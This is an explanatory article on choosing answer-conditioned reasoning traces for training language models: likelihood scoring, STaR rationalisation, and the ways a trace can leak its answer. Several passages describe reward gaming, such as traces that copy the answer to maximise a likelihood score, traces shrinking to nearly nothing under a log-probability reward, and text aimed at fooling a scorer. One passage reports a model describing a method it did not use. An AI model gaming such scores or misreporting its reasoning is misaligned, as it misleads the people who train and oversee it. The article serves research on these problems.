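# Selecting reasoning traces that explain an answer without giving it away

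## Why models are asked to explain answers they already know

A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes between a question and its answer, including intermediate calculations, cases it tries and drops, and facts it brings in. Much of the literature calls it a chain of thought or a rationale. Developers train models on these traces because models that learn to reason in writing often solve problems that models trained to answer directly get wrong. Good traces are hard to obtain. A common way to produce them is to show a model a question and its correct answer and ask for the reasoning that leads from one to the other.

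Some traces written in response to that request explain the answer, and others only repeat it at greater length, so anyone who wants to train on the explanations has to pick them out. One possible score for doing this is the sum of how well the trace predicts the answer and how well it predicts the question. In the usual notation, x is the question, y is its known correct answer and z is the trace. A trace is called a rationalisation if its writer saw y beforehand.

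### Likelihoods, and the two models that supply them

Prediction has an exact meaning for a language model. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text, as the RLHF Book's *Definitions* set out, is the product of these conditional probabilities. Products of many numbers below one quickly become tiny, so practitioners take logarithms and add. For an answer of n tokens that follows a question and a trace:

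log p(y | x, z) = log p(y₁ | x, z) + log p(y₂ | x, z, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, z, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This sum is the log-likelihood of the answer. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the better the model predicted the text.

Suppose a model gives probability 0.5 to the first token of a two-token answer and 0.8 to the second. The answer has probability 0.4 and, in natural logarithms, a log-likelihood of −0.69 − 0.22, or about −0.92. A five-token answer in which every token gets 0.8 has probability 0.33 and log-likelihood −1.12. The longer answer scores worse, although the model predicted each of its tokens at least as well as any token of the shorter one. Length normalisation divides each log-likelihood by the number of tokens, which gives −0.46 for the short answer and −0.22 for the long one, so the long answer now scores better.

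Neither version is safe in all uses. EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* points out that the per-token average depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so two models can assign the same likelihood to a string and still have different averages. Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that on multiple-choice tests the division often over-corrects and favours long answers. When several traces are compared on a single question, the answer is the same text each time, so dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the ranking. Normalisation matters when scores are compared across questions, or when the text being scored is the trace itself.

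A likelihood depends on which model computes it, and training pipelines often keep two models. The trained model's weights change during training, while the reference model's weights are frozen. According to Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, the reference model is typically a snapshot of the trained model taken after supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) and before any reinforcement learning. It generates no text during training. The pipeline uses it to compute the probability of each token in a finished text, usually to measure how far the trained model has moved from its starting point. The reference model is useful for scoring traces because its score for a given trace stays the same throughout training, whereas the trained model's score can change with every update.

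### Many answers, few traces

Answers are easy to find in textbooks, examiners' keys and labelled databases, but people seldom write out their reasoning in the long, exploratory form that current models use. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) calls traces of that kind "prohibitively expensive to obtain". *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on inferring formulas from pictures of physical fields, had carefully built traces for only 1,500 of its 15,000 problems. To produce more, the researchers had models imitate or rewrite the good traces for similar problems, but the results contained invented visual cues, inconsistent logic and gaps that were difficult to filter out.

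Copying the reasoning of a stronger model is not always possible either. OpenAI does not expose its models' raw reasoning tokens and offers summaries instead, according to its developer documentation page *Reasoning models*. *Hidden in Plain Sight* reports that in its trials, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-pro often returned abbreviated explanations when asked for full ones.

An alternative is to have the model write its own traces without seeing the answer, then reinforce those that end correctly. This works only for problems that the model sometimes solves. In the form of reinforcement learning that Qu and colleagues describe, an attempt gets a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the update depends on how far each reward is above or below the average for that problem. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the average is 1/8, so the successful attempt gets a weight of 7/8 and each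 failure gets −1/8. If none succeeds, the average is 0, so every weight is 0 and the update for that problem is zero.

Such problems are common. Qu and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 attempts at each problem in a standard mathematics set, and it solved fewer than half of the problems even once. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *ExPO* that training can even make the model worse in this situation, because once the reward signal vanishes, the term that keeps the trained model close to its reference model dominates the update.

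More sampling, or more varied sampling, does not clearly help. Qu and colleagues rewarded the model for spreading probability over more tokens, but the share of unsolved problems barely changed and the model's output grew steadily more random. Another remedy is to give the model part of a solution. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), on a large model from Baidu, describes attaching the opening of a known reasoning trace to hard questions and shortening that opening as the model improves. Qu and colleagues do something similar with the first lines of a human-written solution. Both methods need a solution that has already been written. When a question comes with only its final answer, that answer is the only extra information available to give the model.

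### STaR: the answer as a hint

The practice of giving the model the answer goes back to *STaR* ("Self-Taught Reasoner"), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022). *STaR* started with GPT-J (an open model with six billion parameters), a large set of questions with answers, and a few worked traces. For CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it used ten worked traces and 9,741 training questions.

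1. Place the worked examples in front of each question and have the model write a trace and an answer.
2. Keep the trace if its answer matches the known one. Discard it otherwise.
3. For every question that the model got wrong, mark the correct answer in the prompt and have the model write a new trace.
4. Keep the new trace if it ends in the correct answer, and delete the hint from the stored prompt.
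5. Fine-tune the original model on both groups of traces.
6. Return to the first step, with the newly fine-tuned model as the writer, until accuracy stops rising.

Each round of fine-tuning starts from the original weights to guard against overfitting, so only the model that writes the traces improves from round to round.

The loop stalls without the third and fourth steps, because a model that trains only on problems it has solved gets no signal from the rest. The hint marks the correct answer in the prompt. For example, one prompt asks where a shopper puts grapes just before checking out, lists five places, and has the word "CORRECT" next to "grocery cart". Without the hint, the model samples from p(z | x), the distribution of traces z that it finds natural given the question x. With the hint, it samples from p(z | x, y), where y is the answer. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that this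 may be a better distribution to search, because the model can work backwards from the answer.

Deleting the hint is the step with the largest consequences. The model will face new questions without being given the answer, so the questions in its training examples can't come with the answer either. Each rationalisation enters the training set as though the model had found the answer unaided, but any reasoning that depended on the hint stays in the trace.

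The results were good for the time but uneven. On two-digit addition, accuracy rose from under 1% to 32% after a single round with rationalisation. Without rationalisation, the model tended to master numbers of one length before improving on the next. On CommonsenseQA, a version of GPT-J trained to give answers directly scored 60.0%. STaR scored 68.8% without rationalisation and 72.5% with it, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model thirty times larger. On grade-school word problems, rationalisation raised accuracy only slightly, from 10.1% to 10.7%. The hint had added usable traces for only 0.5% of the training questions there, compared with 8.5% on CommonsenseQA, so it could have little effect.

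Zelikman and colleagues also tested whether sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the output more varied, could replace the hint. At higher temperatures, the model more often reached correct answers through incorrect reasoning, and training on that reasoning made it generalise less well.

The same defect can arise when the model is given a hint, as an example from Zelikman and colleagues shows. In some runs, they left hints in part of the training data so that the model would not lose the ability to use them, and it apparently learned that the final answer always matches the hint. One question said that Billy bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France, and asked where he might have been. The options included an airport and a train station, and the hint gave the train station as the answer. The model wrote that an airport is a place where people can wait for flights,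 and concluded that the answer was therefore the train station. The dataset lists "train station" as correct, which Zelikman and colleagues find surprising, so a check of the final answer accepts this trace even though its reasoning supports the airport.

### Choosing among traces that all end correctly

Recent papers still use rationalisation and try to keep the hint from showing in the trace. *SkillFactory* (2025) supplies the correct answer on questions too difficult for its model, tells the model never to mention the hint, and drops every response that contains the word "hint". *Minerva* (2026), on models for analysing cyber threats, reveals the correct labels for hard items and forbids phrases such as "given the answer". These rules remove open mentions of the hint but don't catch traces that rely on it silently. The *SkillFactory* prompt somewhat encourages such traces by suggesting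 that the model express doubt about its work, try again, and reason toward the hinted answer as if there were no hint, so the doubt may not come from anything in the problem.

Since a model samples its output, a developer can generate several rationalisations of the same answer and keep the best. Suppose the model is told that 17 times 24 is 408 and asked to explain why. One trace multiplies 17 by 20 to get 340 and 17 by 4 to get 68, then adds them. Another just states that the product is well known to be 408. A third miscalculates 17 times 4 as 58, adds this to 340, and still gives 408. All three pass a check of the final answer, but only the first is worth training on.

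Checking a trace's final answer tests its reasoning only indirectly. Zelikman and colleagues adopted the check on the assumption that traces that lead to correct answers are better on the whole than traces that do not. This is plausible when the model does not know the answer, because bad reasoning then usually leads to a wrong one. The assumption loses this support once the model has seen the answer. In *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025), Qwen3-32B wrote traces for medical questions with the correct option in its prompt and instructions to explore other options before concluding. The check discarded less than 5% of these traces, and it gives no basis for choosing among the rest.

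Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) advise against giving the model the answer at all. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, they found that a model trained on rationalisations became less accurate than one trained on traces written without the answer, even though every trace in both sets was correct. Their comparison needed correct traces of both kinds for the same problems, so it covers only problems that the model writing the traces could solve unaided. For a problem that the model never solves, the only alternative to a rationalisation is to have no trace.

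People could read the candidate traces and choose among them, but that brings back much of the expense that rationalisation was meant to avoid. Zelikman and colleagues noted in 2022 that easily guessed questions, such as those with two options, yield many poor traces with correct endings, and that nobody had a good way to filter them. Showing the model the answer is the extreme case of an easy guess. Selection needs a graded measure that can differ between two traces with the same last line. The most readily available is the log-likelihood of the answer given the trace, but a trace can raise that simply by copying the answer.

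## How well a trace predicts the answer

The answer term, log p(y | x, z), is the trained model's log-likelihood of the known answer y given the question x and the trace z. To compute it, a developer places the trace after the question, appends the known answer, and runs the model once over the whole text without generating new text. The developer then adds up the log probabilities of the answer's tokens.

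Most traces end by stating their own answer, which has to be removed before scoring. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) cuts each response just before the box that holds its final answer and puts the known answer in the box instead. Without the cut, the model would read the answer just before predicting it, and every trace that ends correctly would score close to zero. The cut removes only the final boxed answer, so any mention of the answer earlier in the trace stays.

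For the three explanations of why 17 times 24 is 408, suppose the model treats 408 as one token and gives it probability 0.4 from the question alone, a log-likelihood of −0.92. After the trace that correctly reaches 340 plus 68, the probability might be 0.97, which scores −0.03. After the trace that wrongly reaches 340 plus 58, the model predicts 398, so the probability of 408 might be 0.05, which scores −3.00. The answer term therefore catches an error that a check of the final answer misses. After the trace that just states that the product is well known to be 408, the probability might be 0.99, which scores −0.01, the best of the three.

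### Combining the tokens of a longer answer

An answer of several tokens yields several probabilities, and the way a developer combines them can change which trace wins. Suppose three traces precede the same four-token answer:

| Trace | Token probabilities | Sum of logs | Mean of logs | Product | Mean probability | Lowest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | −2.62 | −0.65 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.1 |
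| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | −2.04 | −0.51 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.3 | −1.23 | −0.31 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.3 |

The sum of the log probabilities, their mean and the product of the probabilities always rank the traces for a single question in the same order, which here is C, B, A. The mean probability puts A above B because the high probabilities of three tokens under A outweigh the very low probability of the fourth. Ranking by the lowest token probability alone puts B first.

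Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Native Reasoning Models* that easy tokens can dominate the mean probability, so a trivial or empty trace may earn a good reward. They tried a geometric mean, which a single token with near-zero probability pulls down, and a weighted sum that gives more weight to tokens that are hard for the model to predict without a trace. When they trained Llama models on 200,000 question-answer pairs, the mean-probability reward soon led to short, repetitive traces, while their own rewards kept the traces long and varied.

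In other settings the worst tokens deserve less weight. In *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text*, Ranard (2026) found that a few very badly predicted tokens could dominate the average when a model scored equations. If a text closely matches the target for several tokens, the scoring model's predictions become confident, and the next small difference lowers the score sharply, even when it is mathematically harmless. Ranard therefore sets a floor of −2 on each token's score. With the target X + A + B, a text that gave the last two letters in reverse order scored −0.71 per token without this floor and −0.41 with it. The floor makes sense for answers that could take many equivalent forms, but it is riskier for a short answer, because the one token that the trace fails to explain may be the substance of the answer.

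Ranking traces for one question by this term alone gives the same order whether a developer uses the probability or its logarithm. The choice matters a lot in reinforcement learning, where the update depends on the size of the reward. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) reports an average log-likelihood of about −1.29 per token for one of its Llama models on mathematical proofs. At that rate, a 100-token proof has a probability of roughly 10⁻⁵⁶. A far better trace might raise the probability to 10⁻⁵⁰, which is still practically zero, but the log-likelihood would rise by about 14.

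### Why the trained model does the scoring

The answer term is meant to find traces that help a particular learner at its present stage, so it has to be computed from that learner's own probabilities. For example, a trace that skips two lines of algebra may help a strong model, which can fill the gap, but be useless to a weaker one.

The price is a score that moves. In the form of reinforcement learning that Kwiatkowski and colleagues study, the expected update for a question with answer y is the average, over the traces z that the model writes, of

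log p(y | x, z) · ∇ log p(z | x) + ∇ log p(y | x, z)

where ∇ marks the direction in which to change the weights to increase the quantity after it. The first part makes a trace more likely the better it predicts the answer. The second part makes the answer more likely after whatever trace the model happened to write, as ordinary fine-tuning would. So the model learns to write traces and to read answers off them at the same time. A trace might score −2 early in training and −0.5 later without a word of it having changed. The order of two traces can also change, for instance when the model becomes able to follow the terser one. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of the model, and a developer who selects repeatedly has to compute them afresh.

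When the model can answer a question without a trace, nearly every sensible trace scores near zero. Several methods therefore subtract log p(y | x), the log-likelihood of the answer without a trace. The difference, which Ranard calls the likelihood lift, shows whether a trace helped. The subtraction doesn't change how traces for the same question rank while the model is fixed, because the same number is subtracted from every score.

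### Evidence that the signal is useful

Answer likelihood agrees fairly well with human judgement of whether a response is right. RLPR is a training method that rewards the mean probability of the answer's tokens. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic grading, puts this reward's agreement with human labels on general questions at about 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A rule-based checker reached 0.61 and a model trained to check answers reached 0.69. According to the review, probability rewards give too little credit to correct paraphrases. This is less of a problem when every candidate trace is scored against the same fixed answer.

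Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of such rewards. They trained two instruction-tuned models of about three billion parameters, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen, on four datasets. MATH and DeepScaleR contain mathematics problems with short answers that a program can check. NuminaProof contains proofs and Alpaca general instructions, mostly with long answers that no simple program can check. On the short-answer sets, the share of problems solved when the model always chose its most probable next token was, in per cent:

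| Model and dataset | Reward for correct answers only | Log-probability | Probability | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7 | 43.3 | 44.2 | 44.0 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9 | 56.8 | 56.5 | 57.4 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6 | 32.4 | 31.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3 | 37.9 | 38.7 | 39.2 |

Before training, the models had solved between 10% and 21%. Most differences between rewards are small, and each figure averages only two runs, but rewarding the likelihood of the answer clearly works about as well as checking the answer directly. Piao and Park got a similar result with Qwen2.5, where a log-likelihood reward matched a correct-or-not reward on mathematics and science (both averaged 31.5%) and did better on general knowledge (36.4% against 34.6%).

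The log-probability reward did worse when the models sampled their answers at temperature 1. At that setting, Llama trained with this reward solved 34.7% of the MATH problems, compared with 41.4% after training on correctness alone. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that training on log-probability leads a model to spread some probability over all plausible answers, because the reward heavily penalizes confidently missing the right one. The reward did worse still in Wang and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, where it averaged 49.0 over nine benchmarks, compared with 50.8 for the mean probability, 56.2 for the sum weighted towards hard tokens, and 46.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues began with base models and a broad mixture of tasks, so the two studies don't contradict each other directly, but they don't settle how best to combine the tokens.

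On long answers, the models learned almost nothing about proofs from the plain probability reward, as the arithmetic above would suggest. The log-probability reward did as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the answers, but it did so by nearly eliminating the trace. Llama's traces on NuminaProof shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting. Kwiatkowski and colleagues can't fully explain this, but they found that, before training, longer traces went with lower answer likelihoods, which would push a model towards shorter traces from the start. When they penalised short traces or held the model closer to its starting point, the traces stayed long and performance suffered. Choosing among finished traces doesn't shorten them, but the same correlation could favour the shortest candidate.

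The experiments so far use the answer term as a reward. In *It Helps to Take a Second Opinion*, Patnaik, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) used answer likelihood to choose between traces, in a method called COALITION. They fine-tuned two variants of a small model on different halves of a dataset so that they would reason differently. Each variant wrote a trace for every question, then revised both its own trace and the other's. A fixed version of the same model scored these candidates by the probability it gave to the correct answer. The researchers then trained the variants on the resulting pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred text more probable relative to a rejected one. They used a pair only if the preferred trace made the correct answer more probable than it was without a trace.

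With Llama3-8B, COALITION solved 81.1% of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K, against 75.9% for the instruction-tuned model without traces. When Patnaik and colleagues had the small model rate the traces in words instead, accuracy fell to 78.2% on GSM8K and from 82.1% to 77.5% on CommonsenseQA. When the winning trace didn't have to beat an empty one, GSM8K accuracy fell to 75.5%, which suggests that the better of two unhelpful traces is still poor training data. The traces behind these gains were written without access to the answer, so a high score could seldom come from copying it.

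*Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to rationalisations. It predicts what a particular person would say next in a conversation, using examples of the person's past remarks with the reasoning behind them filled in by a model. In the paper's example, someone in a café orders orange juice. "I was feeling thirsty" is consistent with the order but would fit water better, whereas "I like orange juice" lets a reader predict it. Recon draws four rationalisations for each past remark, hides the remark, and asks a model to reconstruct it from the context and one rationalisation at a time. A judge model then picks the reconstruction closest to the original. This method estimates predictive value by sampling and comparison, without computing a log-likelihood, and a good paraphrase gets credit.

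The experiments covered two Supreme Court justices, two British prime ministers, two podcast hosts and two Reddit users. Predictions based on selected rationalisations beat those based on unselected ones in 54.7% of decided comparisons with Qwen3-8B and 53.5% with GPT-5-mini. The same judge selected the rationalisations and decided the comparisons. With a judge from another model family, the Qwen figure was 52.1%, with a confidence interval from 50.4% to 53.9%, so the advantage is real but slight. Two human raters gave a higher figure, 60.7%, on a sample of 100 pairs from GPT-5-mini. Training a model to write rationalisations that score well helped more, with a win rate of 70.0% for Qwen3-4B, but only on the prime ministers.

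*Recon* also bears on the choice of scorer, because rationalisations that predict well for one model are apparently less useful to another. Qwen3-8B had a win rate of 54.7% with its own rationalisations and 52.4% with those written and selected with GPT-5-mini. Rationalisations from Qwen3-8B did not significantly help GPT-5-mini.

To discourage copying, Zhu and colleagues use a prompt that forbids quoting or alluding to the hidden remark. In training, they also subtract a double-weighted penalty when the rationalisation repeats the remark almost word for word.

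### Why a copy wins

The case against selecting by the answer term alone can be set out in steps.

1. The answer term cannot exceed zero.
2. A trace that contains the answer brings the term close to zero.
3. Therefore no derivation, however good, can beat such a trace by more than a trivial margin.
4. When a model that has seen the answer writes many candidates, some are likely to contain it.
5. Therefore keeping the highest-scoring candidate tends to keep a copy, and at best does nothing to exclude one.

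The first premise is a fact about logarithms of probabilities, and Ranard's measurements support the second. The scoring model's average log-likelihood for X + A + B was −0.008 per token when its context already contained that string in a matching equation, compared with −3.305 when the context contained nothing helpful. A perfect derivation could therefore score at most 0.008 per token higher than the copy.

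The fourth premise depends on how many candidates the developer draws. If one rationalisation in twenty gives the answer away, a batch of 4 has a 19% chance of containing at least one such trace, a batch of 16 has a 56% chance, and a batch of 64 has a 96% chance. Drawing more candidates normally helps find a better trace, but here it also makes it more likely that the selected trace will give the answer away. *P2S* (2026), which rewards reasoning by the log-probability of the true answer under the model in training, faces this risk in one step. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), it generates candidate traces from the question and answer together, filters them, and keeps the one with the highest reference likelihood. The risk therefore depends largely on which traces the filter removes.

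When the answer is easy, a good derivation also scores close to zero, as the correct multiplication did at −0.03. The term can then barely separate the derivation from the copy, so chance or wording decides between them. On harder answers the copy scores higher, because a small model may be unsure of the conclusion even after a long, valid argument, but it can repeat a number it has just read without understanding the argument. Developers use rationalisation mainly for hard questions, where copying has the greatest advantage.

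Ranard's benchmark gives an idea of its size. It consists of 1,363 displayed equations from 138 recent physics and mathematics papers, each cut off partway. A model reads the preceding 10,000 characters and the start of the equation, then writes a forecast of the rest. A separate model scores how far the forecast raises the likelihood of the true ending. Since the forecasting model never sees the ending, its forecasts are honest. For comparison, Ranard gave the scorer other texts in place of the forecast, including the true ending itself. On a subset of 731 equations, with Qwen3-8B as the scorer, the average gains per token (with the floor of −2) were:

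| Text given to the scorer | Gain over no text |
|---|---|
| Recent passage from the paper, about as long as the ending | 0.096 |
| Recent passage, three times as long | 0.164 |
| Forecast by GPT-5.5 | 0.298 |
| The true ending | 0.569 |

The literal copy gained almost twice as much as a strong model's forecast. Surrounding text that forecast nothing gained more than half as much as the forecast, so copying is not the only shortcut. To probe such shortcuts, Ranard fine-tuned the scorer to predict endings from context alone, imitating the effect of a text that only primes the scorer. On papers held out from the fine-tuning, GPT-5.5's forecasts still beat this control by 0.082 per token, but those of the smaller GPT-5.4 nano did not. Ranard notes that the tests don't cover texts that mix a real forecast with tricks aimed at the scorer, or strings found by optimising against it. Nobody trained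 a forecaster on the score either, and doing so might reveal more shortcuts.

A copy is not provably the best possible text, as Ranard also notes, and the scoring prompt was designed to make copying natural. With a different layout, a model might give less weight to a bare assertion, particularly if the reasoning around it pointed to a different answer. The argument only requires that copies usually score very well. This problem is older than the current reasoning models. *RORA* (2024) found that measures of how strongly a written explanation supports a label gave inflated scores to explanations that merely restated the label, ranking them above explanations written by people.

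*Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a disproportionately high answer likelihood as a sign that the trace encodes the answer. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite questions so that another model can solve them, penalizes rewrites that raise the answer's likelihood too much. But an explanation that makes a hard problem clear also makes its answer much more likely, so a limit on answer likelihood strict enough to reject every trace that copies the answer would reject that explanation too.

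## What it means for a trace to leak the answer

A reasoning trace can make its answer predictable either by deriving it from the question, with each step following from what came before, or by copying an answer the writer already had.

A trace leaks when it makes the answer predictable by stating, paraphrasing or encoding it, without deriving it. A rough test is to delete every statement of the answer and check whether the remaining steps still lead from the question to the answer. If they do, the trace contains a derivation, even if it also mentioned the answer early. The distinction is less clear for questions of plain fact, such as the capital of Peru, because a writer can only recall the answer and has no way to derive it.

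Some papers use "leak" more broadly. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) count the answer as leaked once a trace states it, even though the models that wrote the traces never saw the answer. They gave weaker models longer and longer openings of these traces on AIME, a set of competition problems with whole-number answers. When the weaker models had to reply at once, 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the point where the trace stated the answer. When they could continue the reasoning, 88.1% came before that point. The openings therefore contained real progress, but a model needed to reason further to turn it into an answer. The answer term resembles the first condition, because the model scores the answer without reasoning further.

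### Four forms of leaking

Suppose the problem is to find the two prime factors of 8051, which are 83 and 97. Someone who didn't know the answer could take every step of a derivation that starts from 90, the first whole number whose square exceeds 8051. The square of 90 is 8100, which is 49 more than 8051. Since 49 is 7 squared, 8051 is (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97.

A verbatim copy states that the factors are 83 and 97. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gives the extreme case, a trace that consists of the sentence "the answer is 5". That trace would score very well on measures of brevity and repetition, but it contains no reasoning.

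A paraphrase gives the same information in other words: "One factor is the largest prime below 89, and the other is the largest prime below 100." Neither factor appears in the text, but any reader with a list of primes can recover both.

An answer-first argument states the result and then defends it: "The factors are 83 and 97. To see this, add 80 × 97 = 7760 and 3 × 97 = 291, which gives 8051." The argument correctly confirms the factorisation, but a student could learn from it only how to check a factorisation, not how to find one.

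The remaining form is the unexplained use of an intermediate result that only someone who knew the answer would pick: "8051 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so try 83. It goes in exactly 97 times." The giveaway is the unexplained jump from 5 to 83, since a trace that tried 7, 11, 13 and so on would also reach 83. This form is the hardest to spot because every statement is correct and the conclusion comes last. *Steer, Don't Tell* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same behavior in models that work from a reference solution, which can exploit the final answer and intermediate results to take steps that would be unlikely without them.

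### Leaking, error and hindsight

Errors and leaks can occur separately or together. The answer-first argument about 8051 leaks but contains no error. The earlier trace that added 340 and 58 and still concluded 408 has both faults, because its conclusion can't have come from its own arithmetic. An error followed by the right answer is therefore a sign of a leak.

Writing a trace when the answer is already known is not a leak either, since textbook authors know their answers and still write derivations. *CoTranslator* (Tang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instructs its model judge to record separately whether a trace acknowledges an answer supplied from outside, whether it uses that answer to bypass required reasoning, and whether it contains a complete derivation that never takes the answer as a premise.

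Leaks also occur in traces whose writers were never given the answer. A model may remember the answer to a well-known problem from its training data or guess it correctly. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that on hard competition problems, such as those from the Putnam exam for university students, models sometimes made nonsensical leaps and still gave the correct solution.

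The same paper has an example of the opposite kind. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku partly used something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, but when asked for its method, it described carrying the one. That description is inaccurate, but it would be fine as a trace for a learner, because whether a trace leaks depends on its text rather than the computation behind it, and carrying the one does derive 95 from the question.

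For this reason, removing the hint isn't enough to show whether a trace leaks the answer. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) classes a trace as shortcut reasoning if the model answers correctly with a hint and incorrectly without it. This is a sensible way to find out whether a model relied on the hint. But by this test, every rationalisation of a problem the model can't solve unaided would count as shortcut reasoning, even a sound derivation.

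### How often people's own explanations leaked

Explanations written by people leaked answers before language models were used for rationalisation. CoS-E and ECQA are collections of explanations that paid workers wrote for CommonsenseQA, the test of everyday knowledge also used for STaR. ECQA came later and was meant to be more thorough, with reasons for and against each option. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) asked three raters to judge the explanations for 120 questions. By majority vote, 43.3% of the CoS-E explanations and 83.3% of the ECQA explanations leaked the correct answer.

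The raters often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.30 for CoS-E and 0.26 for ECQA, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.73 in an indirect test, where raters saw an explanation and the answer options without the question and tried to guess the answer. They guessed correctly for 43% of CoS-E explanations and 78% of ECQA explanations.

ECQA leaked more often than CoS-E but was the better collection. Raters found useful background knowledge in 85.8% of its explanations, compared with 30.0% for CoS-E. Both tests count any explanation that reveals the answer, even one that gives good reasons for it, so the rates overstate leaking in the narrower sense. Sun and colleagues separated the two properties by sorting all 1,221 explanations in the CoS-E development set. They then gave the explanations to a T5 model (a small language model of the time) that they had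 trained to answer questions using CoS-E explanations.

| Type of explanation | Share of CoS-E | T5 accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge, no leak | 4.8% | 71.2% |
| Background knowledge and leak | 6.7% | 97.6% |
| Leak only | 44.8% | 96.3% |
| Neither | 43.7% | 58.0% |

"Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it" provides knowledge without leaking the answer, because it helps a reader see that a punctured basketball would not be full of air. "Discount shop retail shop", written to explain where to find a cheap book, only repeats the answer, "discount store". When explanations leaked the answer, the model's accuracy was little more than one percentage point higher if they also contained knowledge. The categories contain different questions, and the first has only 59, but this pattern makes answer likelihood unsafe as the sole criterion.

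ECQA also shows why the order of sentences in a trace matters. All its explanations begin with the correct option. A T5 model trained with explanations for 5% of the questions scored 93.9% when the test explanations kept this order, but 76.7% after Sun and colleagues shuffled the sentences. The model had apparently learned in part to pick whichever option came first.

T5 models trained to write explanations also leaked the answer, although they saw only the question and the options. On the same 120 questions, raters found leaks in 40.8% of the explanations generated in the style of CoS-E and 64.2% of those in the style of ECQA. In this round they also found leaks in 51.7% of the human-written CoS-E explanations and 89.2% of the ECQA ones, several points higher than before, so the exact rates are not very reliable.

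### What string matching and model judges miss

The simplest way to detect a leak is to search the trace for the answer. This is nearly useless on complete traces, because good reasoning usually reaches the answer before it ends. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, at least 918 of the 935 traces in each set contained the answer in the reasoning, whether or not the model had seen the answer beforehand.

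The position of the answer is more informative. Lee and colleagues call a trace answer-first if it states the correct answer within the first fifth of the reasoning. When a model was given the answer, 47.4% of its traces were answer-first, compared with 26.6% when it was not. Telling the model to derive the result before revealing it lowered the first figure to 36.0%. A filter that removed answer-first traces would also discard more than a quarter of the traces written without the answer. This is partly because some problems tend to produce early answers either way. On problems where the model stated the answer early when given it, it also did so 48.9% of the time without it, compared with 6.0% on the other problems. Some answers are presumably easy to guess, or are small numbers that appear in the working anyway.

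String matching works better for longer answers. For programming problems, Lee and colleagues searched the reasoning for verbatim fragments of the reference solution. These fragments appeared in 92.1% of traces from the model that had the solution, compared with 12.2% of the others.

Searching a trace for the exact answer misses paraphrases, and a trace may state an answer with several parts one part at a time. The answer to a ZebraLogic logic puzzle, for example, is a completed table. When the weaker models in Cheng and colleagues' experiment had to answer immediately, 40.1% of their first correct solutions came before the trace had stated the whole table. On average, the trace had stated 82.8% of the table's entries by the first correct solution. Cheng and colleagues used string matching only for AIME, and used a language model to help detect stated answers in the other two tests.

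A model judge can recognise a reworded answer, but only in the messages passed to it. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026) first searches each message for the digits of the answer and passes only the matches to a judge. The judge agreed well with two human annotators (0.88 for students' messages and 0.81 for tutors', on 30 examples each). But if a tutor hinted at 12 as "the number of months in a year", the digit search would miss the message and the judge would not check it.

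The judge's instructions also limit which leaks it can catch. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), the judge receives the correct answer and a hint, and checks whether the hint states that answer or an equivalent value. The prompt counts methods and partial set-ups as harmless and instructs the judge not to solve the problem. These rules make sense for hints, which are supposed to suggest a method. But a judge with the same rules would accept a rationalisation that went straight to 83, as long as it left out 97. To reject it, the judge would have to check whether the question gives any reason to try 83, which requires seeing the question and making some attempt to solve it.

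### Three measures of anchoring

Peng and colleagues more directly measure dependence on the answer, which they call anchoring. They define three scores for a question x, an answer y and a trace z.

Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive vocabulary that reappears in the trace:

A_lex = Σ idf(w) · min(n_z(w), n_y(w)) / Σ idf(w) · n_y(w)

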